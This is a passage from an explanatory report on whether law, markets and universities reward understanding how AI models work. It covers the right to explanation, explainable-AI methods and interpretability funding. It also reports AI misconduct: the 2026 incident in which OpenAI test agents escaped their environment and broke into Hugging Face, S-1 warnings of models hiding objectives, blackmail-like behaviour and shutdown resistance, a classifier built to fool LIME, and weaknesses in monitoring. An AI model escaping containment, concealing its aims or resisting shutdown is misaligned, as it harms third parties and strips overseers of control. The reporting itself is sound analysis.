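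| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Much the same, with incidents reported in 72 hours | A short statement of what happened |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Much the same, plus yearly audits from 2028 | Findings of an outside auditor |
| US federal framework | August 2026 | Early access for the government, in principle voluntary | Unknown |

### Europe's right to explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, offers a test of whether a law that does demand explanations produces the research to support them. It entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes an important decision about them, such as refusing a loan. A non-binding passage in its preamble adds a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached".

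In 2016 the researchers Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation created a right to explanation, and saw an opportunity for computer scientists to design algorithms that could provide such explanations. A year later Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that no such right existed, because the regulation's binding articles required only general information about how a system works.

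In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled mostly in favour of requiring explanations for automated decisions. An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that the firm could instead explain how much the result would have changed if the customer's personal data had been different.

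Researchers already had a method for this. In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and the computer scientist Chris Russell had proposed counterfactual explanations, with the GDPR explicitly in mind. Let x be an applicant's data and f the system that decides. The method searches for

the x′ closest to x for which f(x′) = approve

and reports the difference. Their example is a person who earned £30,000 and was refused a loan, but would have been offered one with an income of £45,000.

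An applicant can use that answer, but finding it only requires trying different inputs and reading the outputs. The paper's title says the method works "without opening the black box". A bank could send out a million accurate counterfactuals and still be unable to predict how its system would treat a new kind of applicant. The law led to research that met its aim, which was to give a person a reason they could understand and contest. That aim is worthwhile for data protection, but it has little to do with predicting how an AI agent will behave in untested conditions.

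### Plausible and faithful explanations

The GDPR was only one reason for the growth of explainable AI, the field that tries to explain a model's outputs to users. Some of the field's methods were older than the regulation. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced an explainable AI programme in 2016 because soldiers and intelligence analysts needed to know when to trust a machine's advice.

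The programme ran from 2017 to 2021. David Gunning and colleagues, who helped to run it, reported that about 12,700 people took part in its user studies. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions. The explanations improved participants' work only when the task was hard enough for help to matter, and complicated explanations could hinder it.

These studies measured whether explanations helped users, not whether the explanations were true. Researchers call an explanation plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it reflects what the model computed. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested the faithfulness of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly drove a network's decision. They erased what the network had learned by replacing its weights with random ones, yet several popular methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps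 had looked convincing largely because they traced the outlines of objects.

LIME, a widely used method from 2016, explains a single decision by making many altered copies of the input, recording the model's answer to each, and fitting a simple weighted sum to the answers. The largest weights are supposed to show which facts mattered most. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues built a classifier that judged real people entirely by race. LIME's altered copies don't look quite like real people, so the classifier could detect them and base its answers on an irrelevant feature. LIME then usually gave the largest weight to that feature. Volkswagen's emissions software used the same trick. A regulator who accepted LIME reports as evidence would have approved the classifier.

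Language models can produce misleading explanations without anyone designing them to. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always "(A)". The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote explanations that justified the choice without mentioning the pattern.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has a more basic objection. A simple explanation of a complicated model must be wrong in some cases, because if it always matched the model, one could use the explanation instead. She recommends using models simple enough to read whenever the stakes are high. This works well for many decisions based on tables of data, such as credit scoring, where simple models are often about as accurate, but nobody has a readable substitute for a large language model.

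Along with comforting pictures, DARPA's programme produced some understanding, because it left researchers free to look inside networks, which no law had required them to do. It helped to fund work by David Bau and colleagues on single neurons in image networks. When they switched off the neurons associated with trees in a network that generates pictures, the trees disappeared and much of the scene stayed the same. This is evidence that those neurons helped cause the trees to appear, and the work was a forerunner of the neuron studies of 2026.

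### Public money for understanding

The US government acknowledged the gap in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which says that "the inner workings of frontier AI systems are poorly understood". The plan recommends that DARPA run a programme on interpretability, control and robustness with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. It does not specify any funding for the programme.

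Other commitments have budgets:

- In 2020 the NSF and the private Simons Foundation gave two university groups $10 million each over five years to work on the theory of deep learning. In a 2021 review, members of one group explained how a model can fit noisy training data exactly and still predict well. Their proofs mostly concern linear models and networks that behave like them.
- The NSF gave $9 million to the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Bau that lets university researchers examine and alter the internal workings of large open models they could not afford to run themselves.
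- Britain's AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the fund had £27 million and had chosen about 60 projects. Its topics include interpretability and learning theory, but the grants are too recent to judge by results.
- Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, which aims to prove mathematically that an AI system's proposed actions meet a specification. If it succeeds, people could use a model safely in some settings without knowing how it works.

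These sums are modest. If the whole Alignment Project fund were divided equally, each of its first projects would get about £450,000, enough for a few researchers for a year or two. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the total, so even this public fund depends partly on a company whose models it may help to assess. But theory costs little compared with training frontier models, and Griffith founded the study of fracture with glass tubes and bulbs. Access to recent models and the computing power to study them may be harder to get than money for salaries. SB 53 creates a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), but planning a cluster doesn't itself give researchers any computing power.

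The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended in 2026 that Congress give CAISI at least $84 million a year and that DARPA and the NSF fund research on "verification". Much of this work would help governments check what happens in data centres, including those of foreign rivals. It would make an agreement to slow AI development easier to enforce, but it would not explain what any model had learned.

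### Requiring a theory that doesn't exist

A law that required a full explanation of every frontier model today would either ban them all or accept explanations that only sound convincing. The history of saliency maps and LIME makes the second outcome quite likely. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in 2025 that interpretability was too immature for a mandate because lawmakers would not know what to ask for. He preferred to make companies disclose how they use interpretability and let them compete on it. He has a stake in the question, since a mandate would bind Anthropic, but his argument is sound if the mandate requires a complete explanation.

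Hyperdimensional quotes a US Senate roadmap that called for explainability requirements on high-risk uses, and argues that rules expecting perfect explainability "are unlikely to age well". That is probably right, but it doesn't count against rules that reward partial understanding.

Others would withhold permission where evidence is missing. Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed in *Science* in 2024 that governments should not let developers build sufficiently capable agents that plan over long periods, because such an agent might recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then. Such a ban doesn't require regulators to know what a good theory looks like. It gives developers a reason to find one, but an equally strong reason to lobby against the ban, move abroad or argue that their agent falls just below the threshold. In the United States, Congress would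 also have to pass a new law.

Between a ban and a disclosure rule, regulators could test the developer's understanding directly. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, suggested this in 2023. One version asks developers to predict how a model will behave in new situations before anyone runs it there. Suppose two teams study the same agent, and a regulator picks three situations that neither has seen. Each team predicts how often the agent will break a rule, and its score is the average of

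(predicted rate − observed rate)²

Suppose the agent breaks the rule 0%, 2% and 40% of the time in three situations. A team that predicted 1% for each would score about 0.051. A team that predicted 0%, 5% and 35% would score about 0.001, roughly 45 times better. The agent is equally dangerous in both cases, but the second team knew the third situation was dangerous and could have kept the agent out of it. A regulator could start by permitting low-stakes uses and allow riskier ones as the scores improved, much as the nuclear regulator eventually accepted realistic calculations in place of pessimistic assumptions.

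Testing how well developers can predict their systems' behaviour would give regulators the measure of understanding that AI law lacks, and developers could use any method that worked, including ones not yet invented. Hubinger's objection, the main one, is that a team that predicts ordinary behaviour well may still fail to predict a rare and deliberate betrayal. A developer could also train a second network to forecast the first and get good scores without anyone understanding either network.

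In a more direct test for hidden aims, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model in 2025 to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded within 90 minutes. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. The experimenters had planted the objective, which may have made it easier to find than one that arises by accident. Still, the result suggests that a regulator who wants evidence of this quality would have to give examiners far more access than New York or California requires, along with the staff and computing power to use it.

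## Do markets and universities reward understanding AI?

No law yet requires developers to predict what their models will do, so most of the reward for understanding them must come from customers, investors, insurers and other researchers. So far these groups have generously rewarded theory that makes training cheaper, but have given much less for explanations of why a model behaves as it does.

### The alchemy dispute

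In December 2017, Google researcher Ali Rahimi received an award at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for a paper he and Benjamin Recht had written ten years earlier. In his speech, he complained that machine learning had become alchemy. He acknowledged that alchemy had worked to some extent, according to the technology news site Synced (2017). Rahimi thought alchemy was good enough for sharing photographs, but not for systems that affect health care and elections.

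In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, Yann LeCun, the head of AI research at Facebook, called the charge insulting and wrong. He argued that engineering has almost always come before theory, because theorists prefer simple problems and won't take up a complicated one until it matters in practice. His examples were the telescope, the steam engine, the aeroplane, radio and the computer. The list is selective. Radio did come before information theory, but engineers built it on the theory of electromagnetism that James Clerk Maxwell had published decades earlier. Alan Turing described a general-purpose computer in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one.

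LeCun had a better argument from the history of AI. Researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years, partly because nobody could prove that training would succeed, even though it often did in practice. They worked instead on methods with tidier mathematics and worse results. If the field had insisted on theory, it might never have produced today's models.

The two sides disagreed less than the word "alchemy" suggested. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that trial and error was important and added that "Math for math's sake won't help." He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems that newcomers could learn from. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) complained that experiment had come to mean beating benchmarks or "trying things until they work", and called "because it worked" a justification of last resort.

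One of the talk's examples was batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between a network's layers during training. Recht admired it but said nobody understood it. Its inventors claimed in 2015 that it works by keeping the range of each layer's inputs steady. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology added random noise just after the rescaling, which made the inputs less steady than in an ordinary network. The network still trained about as well as it did without the noise, so the accepted explanation was probably wrong. Their measurements suggested that batch normalisation instead makes the loss surface smoother, so the gradient stays reliable over a longer step.

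This was the kind of simple experiment that Rahimi had asked for, but it came three years after the method, when language models were already using a different form of normalisation. Capability has grown since 2017 much as LeCun expected. Theorists have taken up neural networks, as he predicted, but they are still explaining methods that engineers chose for other reasons.

### Theory that cuts the cost of computing

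Simon and colleagues give scientific, practical and safety reasons for wanting a theory of deep learning. Their practical case includes results that developers already use, such as scaling laws and ways of choosing settings for large models. Their safety case is mostly about what a theory might one day do.

Scaling laws are empirical, but they are worth a lot of money. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained more than 400 language models and fitted a formula to the results. If N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens, then

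loss = 1.69 + 406/N^0.34 + 411/D^0.28

The first term is the part of the loss that training cannot remove. The other two shrink as the model or the dataset grows. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D computations, so a developer with a fixed budget has to choose between a larger model and more data.

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.99. Hoffmann's team used a similar amount of computation to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, on 1.4 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 1.94. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a large set of exam questions, against 60% for Gopher. It also needed only about a quarter of the computation to run, because the computation per token is roughly proportional to the number of weights.

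In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI found that the published constants fitted the data badly. The main advice, to increase model size and data in about equal proportion, still held. Developers saved a great deal of money by using the formula, even though nobody could derive it and its constants were wrong.

OpenAI predicted the final loss of GPT-4 in advance from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation. It had less success predicting particular abilities. For example, larger models had been doing worse than smaller ones on a test of judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

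The method of tuning a small model and transferring its settings to a large one has more theory behind it. The most important setting is usually the learning rate. Suppose that a neuron adds up signals from n neurons in the layer below. With the usual learning rules, one step changes each of its n weights by roughly the learning rate. These changes tend to push the sum in the same direction, so the neuron's value moves by about n × the learning rate. If developers make the network 32 times wider and keep the same learning rate, the value moves 32 times as far and training may fail. To keep the movement constant, they need

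learning rate for the hidden layers ∝ 1 / width

If a learning rate of 0.0032 works best at a width of 256, the best rate at a width of 8,192 is 0.0001. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues at Microsoft and OpenAI published rules of this kind for every part of a network. They tuned a model with 40 million weights and used its settings to train one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published GPT-3 model of the same size, and the tuning took 7% as much compute as the training run. Trying two settings at full size would have taken twice as much compute as the training run.

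Yang went on to co-found the AI company xAI in 2023, so the market rewarded Yang as well as the theory. Such theory is valuable because AI companies spend so much on computing. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion. A theory that saved 1% of that would be worth $7.5 billion, roughly 200 times the budget of Britain's Alignment Project.

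In Communications of the ACM's *Do We Need A Theory of AI?*, the physicist Adriano Barra says that people who build AI for banks or security "don't care about theories; they just want to be paid", but he recommends theory as a way to save electricity. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich says the field has some theories of how to design AI but none of how a system can operate successfully in a dangerous and open world.

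A theory of a model's aims would be harder to sell than one that saves computation. A saving on computing appears in the next bill, but a developer who understands a model well enough to prevent a disaster can't show customers that the disaster would have happened. Customers want agents that stay within their authority, but they don't need to know why the agents do so. In its own test, OpenAI stopped its agents from exceeding their authorised target without publishing a theory of why they had exceeded it. Commercial demand therefore favours theory that saves computation, but such theory is also ahead because loss is a single number that anyone can measure, and nobody has an equally good measure of what a model is trying to do.

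### Paying to look inside the models

Some companies pay for explanations. In the 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei recalls that for decades most people thought neural networks were impossible to decipher, and credits Chris Olah, now at Anthropic, with one of the first systematic attempts. Amodei wanted interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He also hoped to sell it, especially to industries that need reasons for decisions.

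That year, Anthropic's researchers found that when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet about a carrot, it had settled on the word "rabbit" before it started the second line. When they suppressed the concept of a rabbit inside the model, it wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. This is good evidence of a mechanism, because changing the suspected cause changed the outcome. The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

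Anthropic also uses interpretability in its safety checks. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, its staff suppressed the model's internal signs of suspecting a test, and in some cases the model then behaved worse, which ordinary tests could not have shown. Interpretability is still far from detecting most problems reliably, and the deadline for that goal is now close. Even the neuron methods of late 2026 usually did worse than trained classifiers at spotting harmful text.

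Google DeepMind researchers had run into the same difficulty earlier. In March 2025 they reported that sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for separating a model's activity into concepts, did worse than a simple classifier at recognising users with harmful intentions. In December the team announced a more pragmatic approach. It would stop trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, start from specific safety problems, and judge each method by whether it helped solve them.

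This is sensible for a team that has to show results, and it guards against explanations that only sound convincing. But it moves effort from understanding to safety practice. A classifier can flag harmful intent without anyone knowing how the model forms or uses that idea. If every project has to beat the simplest tool within months, work like Griffith's on glass would look like a failure for thirty years.

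Investors have been more willing to take the risk. Goodfire, the interpretability company where Cammarata works, raised $50 million in 2025 and another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. The second round alone was seven and a half times the National Science Foundation and Simons Foundation grants for deep learning theory. Goodfire offers customers better control of their models, and helps biologists find out what a model has learned from medical or genetic data. Biologists want the explanation itself, because a model that predicts a disease may have picked up a sign of it that doctors don't know. This work may teach the company's researchers a lot about networks in general, but customers will pay for work on the models they use, which may not be the most dangerous ones.

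Banks are another possible source of demand. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) is an interview with two Barclays analysts about their method of monitoring AI with interpretability. British supervisors expect banks to manage the risks of the models they use and to consider how explainable those models are, so banks have a reason to experiment that most software customers lack. But the analysts' method is not yet a condition of purchase, and a bank refusing to buy a model because the developer could not explain it would be stronger evidence of demand.

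### Insurers can refuse the risk

Victorian insurers inspected boilers because they had to pay when one exploded. Insurers could put similar pressure on AI companies, but they can instead exclude AI from their policies. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies with such exclusions. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

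Insurers' main worry is that many losses could happen at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 businesses, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 million loss in a year. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $10 million, and will almost never face more than 25. But suppose all 10,000 businesses use the same model, and a single flaw would affect all of them together. The average loss is still $10 million a year, but each year the insurer now has a 1 in 1,000 chance of owing $10 billion and otherwise owes nothing.

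Real cases would fall somewhere between these extremes, depending on what causes the failures. Insurers need to know where a case falls, so they have a financial interest in understanding models that share the same weights. But they have mostly responded by limiting how much they cover.

Some firms sell AI insurance. The German reinsurer Munich Re has offered guarantees of AI performance since 2018, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched in 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with an audit against its own standard. The Hartford company brought a similar business to America for boilers. The AI company's auditors check an agent's controls and how it responds to attacks. An agent can pass even if no one can explain how it works, so the audits are likely to improve safety practice rather than understanding.

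Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company's warning that no single insurer, and perhaps not the whole industry, "may have sufficient capacity" to cover a catastrophe. The developer's own losses are also limited to what the company is worth. If research would reduce the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point, it would be worth up to $100 billion to society but at most $10 billion to the shareholders of a $1 trillion company.

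Even $10 billion is far more than any company is known to spend on interpretability, so the cap on losses can't be the whole explanation. Executives may also doubt that the research would work, or expect to benefit from whatever their competitors discover.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company had to write in order to sell shares, contains the clearest admission of the gap by any AI company. Filed on 26 October, it describes Anthropic's legal duty to balance its shareholders' interests against a public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI. According to Mills, the filing's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's.

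Several of the warnings concern behaviour that the company can't fully explain or measure:

- Anthropic's models have become better at getting around safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, and Nolan reports that the company's ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".
- Because models now contribute to Anthropic's own research, AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", in a passage quoted by Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*.
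- AI models, including Anthropic's, have behaved in ways that resemble blackmail and have tried to resist being shut down, as Mills notes.
- Existing safeguards "are incomplete" and people or models have already circumvented some of them, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026).

ABC News also quotes Anthropic giving three reasons why an autonomous system might do harm: misalignment with what people intend, mistakes in specifying its objective, and self-preserving behaviour. These would need different remedies. A developer can rewrite a badly specified objective, but that won't help much if the model has acquired some other aim in training. With a good theory, the company could tell which of the three it was facing.

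Admitting ignorance doesn't give a company a reason to reduce it. Under American law, investors can sue a company that leaves a material risk out of its prospectus, so lawyers have good reason to list everything. The same rule doesn't penalise a company that describes a risk accurately and then does nothing about it. The warnings didn't put buyers off either. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares in November, in the largest initial public offering on record.

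Fear of regulation may give companies a commercial motive for research. Ortutay quotes Anthropic's concern that a serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation for all of them. If so, each company benefits when its rivals understand their own models, which gives them all a reason to publish what they learn about safety, but also a reason to let others pay for the research.

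Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus less charitably than the news reports, which stressed how extreme its warnings were. He thinks Anthropic treats alignment mostly as an ordinary business problem and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. Both readings are fair, since no earlier prospectus had warned of human extinction, but this one does not make clear what the company would give up to prevent it.

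### The cost of waiting

Good explanations take time, and the prospectus shows why developers have little of it. Some of Anthropic's computing contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand. Spread evenly over ten years, $750 billion comes to about $205 million a day. A three-month pause in training would be very expensive, though not all of that money would be wasted, because the same computers can serve existing customers. Mowshowitz calls 45% revenue growth in three months disappointing and partly blames the quality of rival models. He also reports that Anthropic expects to lose to its competitors unless it uses AI to build better AI.

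Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy could have made it costly for the company not to understand its models, because it implied that Anthropic would stop training more powerful ones if its safety measures were not ready. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter article on how the promise weakened, one critic heard from employees more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. The article also notes that the original text never explicitly promised a pause, and that it let Anthropic revise its commitments if other developers didn't match them.

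In October 2024 Anthropic replaced some numerical thresholds with looser, qualitative ones, and SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors went ahead. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* observes that every step came at a higher valuation. This is weak evidence of commercial pressure, because the valuation was rising throughout. Kaplan's argument about competitors is better evidence, because it came from Anthropic itself.

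On 18 November, the day before the shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company." The signatories object that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, according to the technology site The Next Web. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. By 24 November, the organisers had counted more than 1,000 names.

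Anthropic had already stated its position on slowing down in its prospectus. According to Mowshowitz, the company will let outside evaluators work inside it, but it thinks any slowdown has to apply to the whole industry. Kaplan's argument is reasonable if the aim is to reduce the total danger, since a lone pause might only let a less careful developer take the lead. It is weaker as an argument about understanding. A company that can't release a model until it has met a demanding standard has a reason to do the research quickly, as reactor owners did after 1974, even if no rival follows.

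Outside shareholders probably can't change Anthropic's policy in either direction. The founders will hold a special share with 50.1% of the ordinary votes, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can appoint most of the directors. So Anthropic could spend heavily on understanding against investors' wishes. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion, so it could afford to do this.

### What universities reward

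University researchers have to publish papers rather than release products. Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined 100 highly cited machine learning papers from two leading conferences and reported in 2022 that 96 of them justified their work by its performance and 84 cited efficiency. Reviewers can easily check a better benchmark score, while an explanation takes longer to judge and may not improve performance.

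Scores can also mislead. In 2017 Gábor Melis and colleagues at DeepMind and the University of Oxford retested several new designs for language models, tuning each with the same care. An older design, the LSTM, outperformed the newer ones. The apparent progress had come largely from better settings, and researchers had been able to publish without finding this out.

Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt complained in 2018 about "mathiness", the use of formulas to impress readers without making anything clearer. Lipton later joined LeCun on a panel about the alchemy charge. The Institute for Advanced Study's *Deep Learning* page describes the panel as a discussion of whether scientific standards were slipping. The growing number of papers has since made careful reviewing harder. NeurIPS, then called NIPS, received about 3,200 papers in 2017 and more than 21,000 in 2025.

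Access is a more serious problem. In 2023 Nur Ahmed and colleagues reported in *Science* that industry's share of the largest AI models had risen from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021. About 70% of new American PhDs in AI went to industry in 2020, compared with 21% in 2004. People who move to a company gain access to its models and computers, but the company decides what they may publish. Yang's rules for transferring settings are the kind of result a company can use immediately.

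In 2024, Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues worked out how a university group could reproduce the training of a language model with one billion weights in 18 days on four graphics processors. The model's developers had used 64 processors for three days. Training a model at the threshold in New York's law, 10²⁶ operations, takes about 55,000 times as much computation, which would take the same four processors roughly 2,700 years.

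Theorists can do a lot without that much computing power. None of the 14 people who wrote the case for learning mechanics lists a frontier AI company as an employer, and almost all work at universities or nonprofit institutes. Besides the government grants, theorists have private funding from the Simons Foundation, which in 2025 began supporting a collaboration on the physics of learning led by Surya Ganguli of Stanford. Researchers like these can spend five years on a question that won't lead to a product, which few company teams can do.

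Universities can derive a law from small networks and test it on open models of moderate size, but only a few companies can test whether it holds for frontier models, which matter most. A company will gladly run that test if the law might reduce its training costs. It has less reason to test a theory that might show its next model to be unsafe, because it would be paying for a result that could delay a release.

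## What did the AI failures of 2026 change?

A visible failure might give developers a stronger reason than the market does to find out why their models misbehave. The events of 2026 help test whether a failure short of catastrophe can do this. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents taking an internal test of hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face, and they did so to improve their chances of passing the test. They obtained only limited private data and hurt nobody.

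OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July. It later called the incident a "warning shot", a failure short of the worst case that suggests worse could follow. The responses aimed to contain AI agents, monitor them more closely, make developers liable for damage, slow development, and understand the cause.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Aim | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Containment | House bill |
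| 23 July | Independent security audits | Monitoring | House bill |
| 28 July | "Pacing the Frontier" | Slowing development | Statement by AI company staff |
| 28 July | Call for root-cause investigations | Understanding | Proposal by METR |
| July and August | OpenAI isolates its tests and watches more of them | Containment, monitoring | Company practice |
| July to September | OpenAI pauses some training and delays a model | Slowing development | Company practice |
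| 26 August | Reports by OpenAI and outside investigators | Understanding | Voluntary |
| 3 September | Call for an agreed pace of development | Slowing development | Statement by state legislators |
| Early September | Outside assessors and a register of auditors | Monitoring | Two California laws |
| September | Duty of care and power to block models | Liability, containment | Draft Senate bill |
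| 29 September | Suit over access to other people's computers | Liability | Lawsuit |
| 9 October | Anthropic cuts its tests off from the live internet | Containment | Company practice |

### From a shutdown bill to a lawsuit

Two days after OpenAI's admission, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026) reports that developers of the most powerful models would have to be able to shut them down, and that the Homeland Security Secretary could order a shutdown. Developers would also have to report incidents and preserve forensic records. Those records would help anyone investigating the cause of an incident, but the bill would not require an investigation.

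The idea of a shutdown requirement already existed, which probably helped Lieu and Moran move so fast on their bill. LaCasse points out in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that California's legislature had passed such a requirement in SB 1047, which was vetoed. On the same day as Lieu and Moran's bill, six House members from both parties proposed that auditors accredited by the Commerce Department check the security of the most powerful models (Reuters, 2026).

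On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools that a slowdown would need. They did not ask any company to slow down yet (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Their main worry was AI that designs its own successors faster than anyone can understand or control them. A slowdown would give researchers time to catch up, but companies could spend that time improving their products instead.

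In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026), the state legislators who had sponsored the frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California called the agents' behaviour a warning shot. They urged the companies to agree immediately on a pace of development that outsiders could verify, and to cooperate until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for capability. Nobody could apply that condition without a way to measure progress on safety, and the legislators did not propose one.

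In the Senate, Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating a bill that would have created a "duty of care". In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) expected the bill as early as mid-September. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could have asked developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The bill's effect on developers' understanding of their systems would depend on what officials accepted as reasonable. If officials decided that nobody should release an agent without being able to predict its behaviour, developers would have a strong reason to learn how. If they accepted whatever the industry already did, more testing and monitoring would be enough.

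Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. Advocacy groups wanted the federal powers but not the override. In a joint letter of 16 September, they asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, and for states to keep the right to go further (Americans for Responsible Innovation [ARI], 2026). Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, meanwhile, were pressing for a vote on their own bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

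By 29 September the talks had stalled. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that it was unclear whether senators could introduce the bill before the November election, and there has been no public sign of progress since. Such delays are normal for Congress, and *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (ABC News, 2026) notes that little followed when a bipartisan Senate group recommended in 2024 spending at least $32 billion on AI and its safeguards over three years. It also quotes Senator Bernie Sanders, who announced a bill to pause advanced AI development because, he said, company leaders admit they "do not fully understand the technology".

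The courts may settle some questions sooner. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group is not asking for money but wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). OpenAI says the suit has no merit.

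At a Senate hearing the next day, Hawley proposed that developers follow the rule "if you break it, you pay for it." The law professor Paul Ohm suggested strict liability when agents cause injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. A developer would then pay even if it had been careful and nobody could have predicted the failure. That would give developers a reason to get better at predicting failures, though only in proportion to the damages they expected to pay. Senators from both parties worried that stricter rules would help China catch up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation to testify.

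### What the companies changed

Companies changed their practices much faster than Congress changed the law. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and a large expansion of automated monitoring. OpenAI now requires automated review of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever that model uses tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. After a severe alert, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

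OpenAI did not need new science for these changes. It already ran such monitors on much of its other work, but not on the tests that went wrong. It estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. In late May, one team had also noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the managers who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what that meant. This fits the argument by Kroll and colleagues that organisations often fail to act on dangers they already know about.

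The new monitoring has weaknesses too. METR's *Updates* page reports that one METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and had found several new vulnerabilities by October. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, told the Senate hearing that even in 2025 people could not fully understand one OpenAI model's reasoning, and that researchers had no reliable technical solution. A monitor that depends on readable reasoning could become less useful as models change.

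OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release next. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that it delayed GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. OpenAI described the delay as expensive, but a few weeks was only enough time to rebuild a test environment, and far too little to develop a theory.

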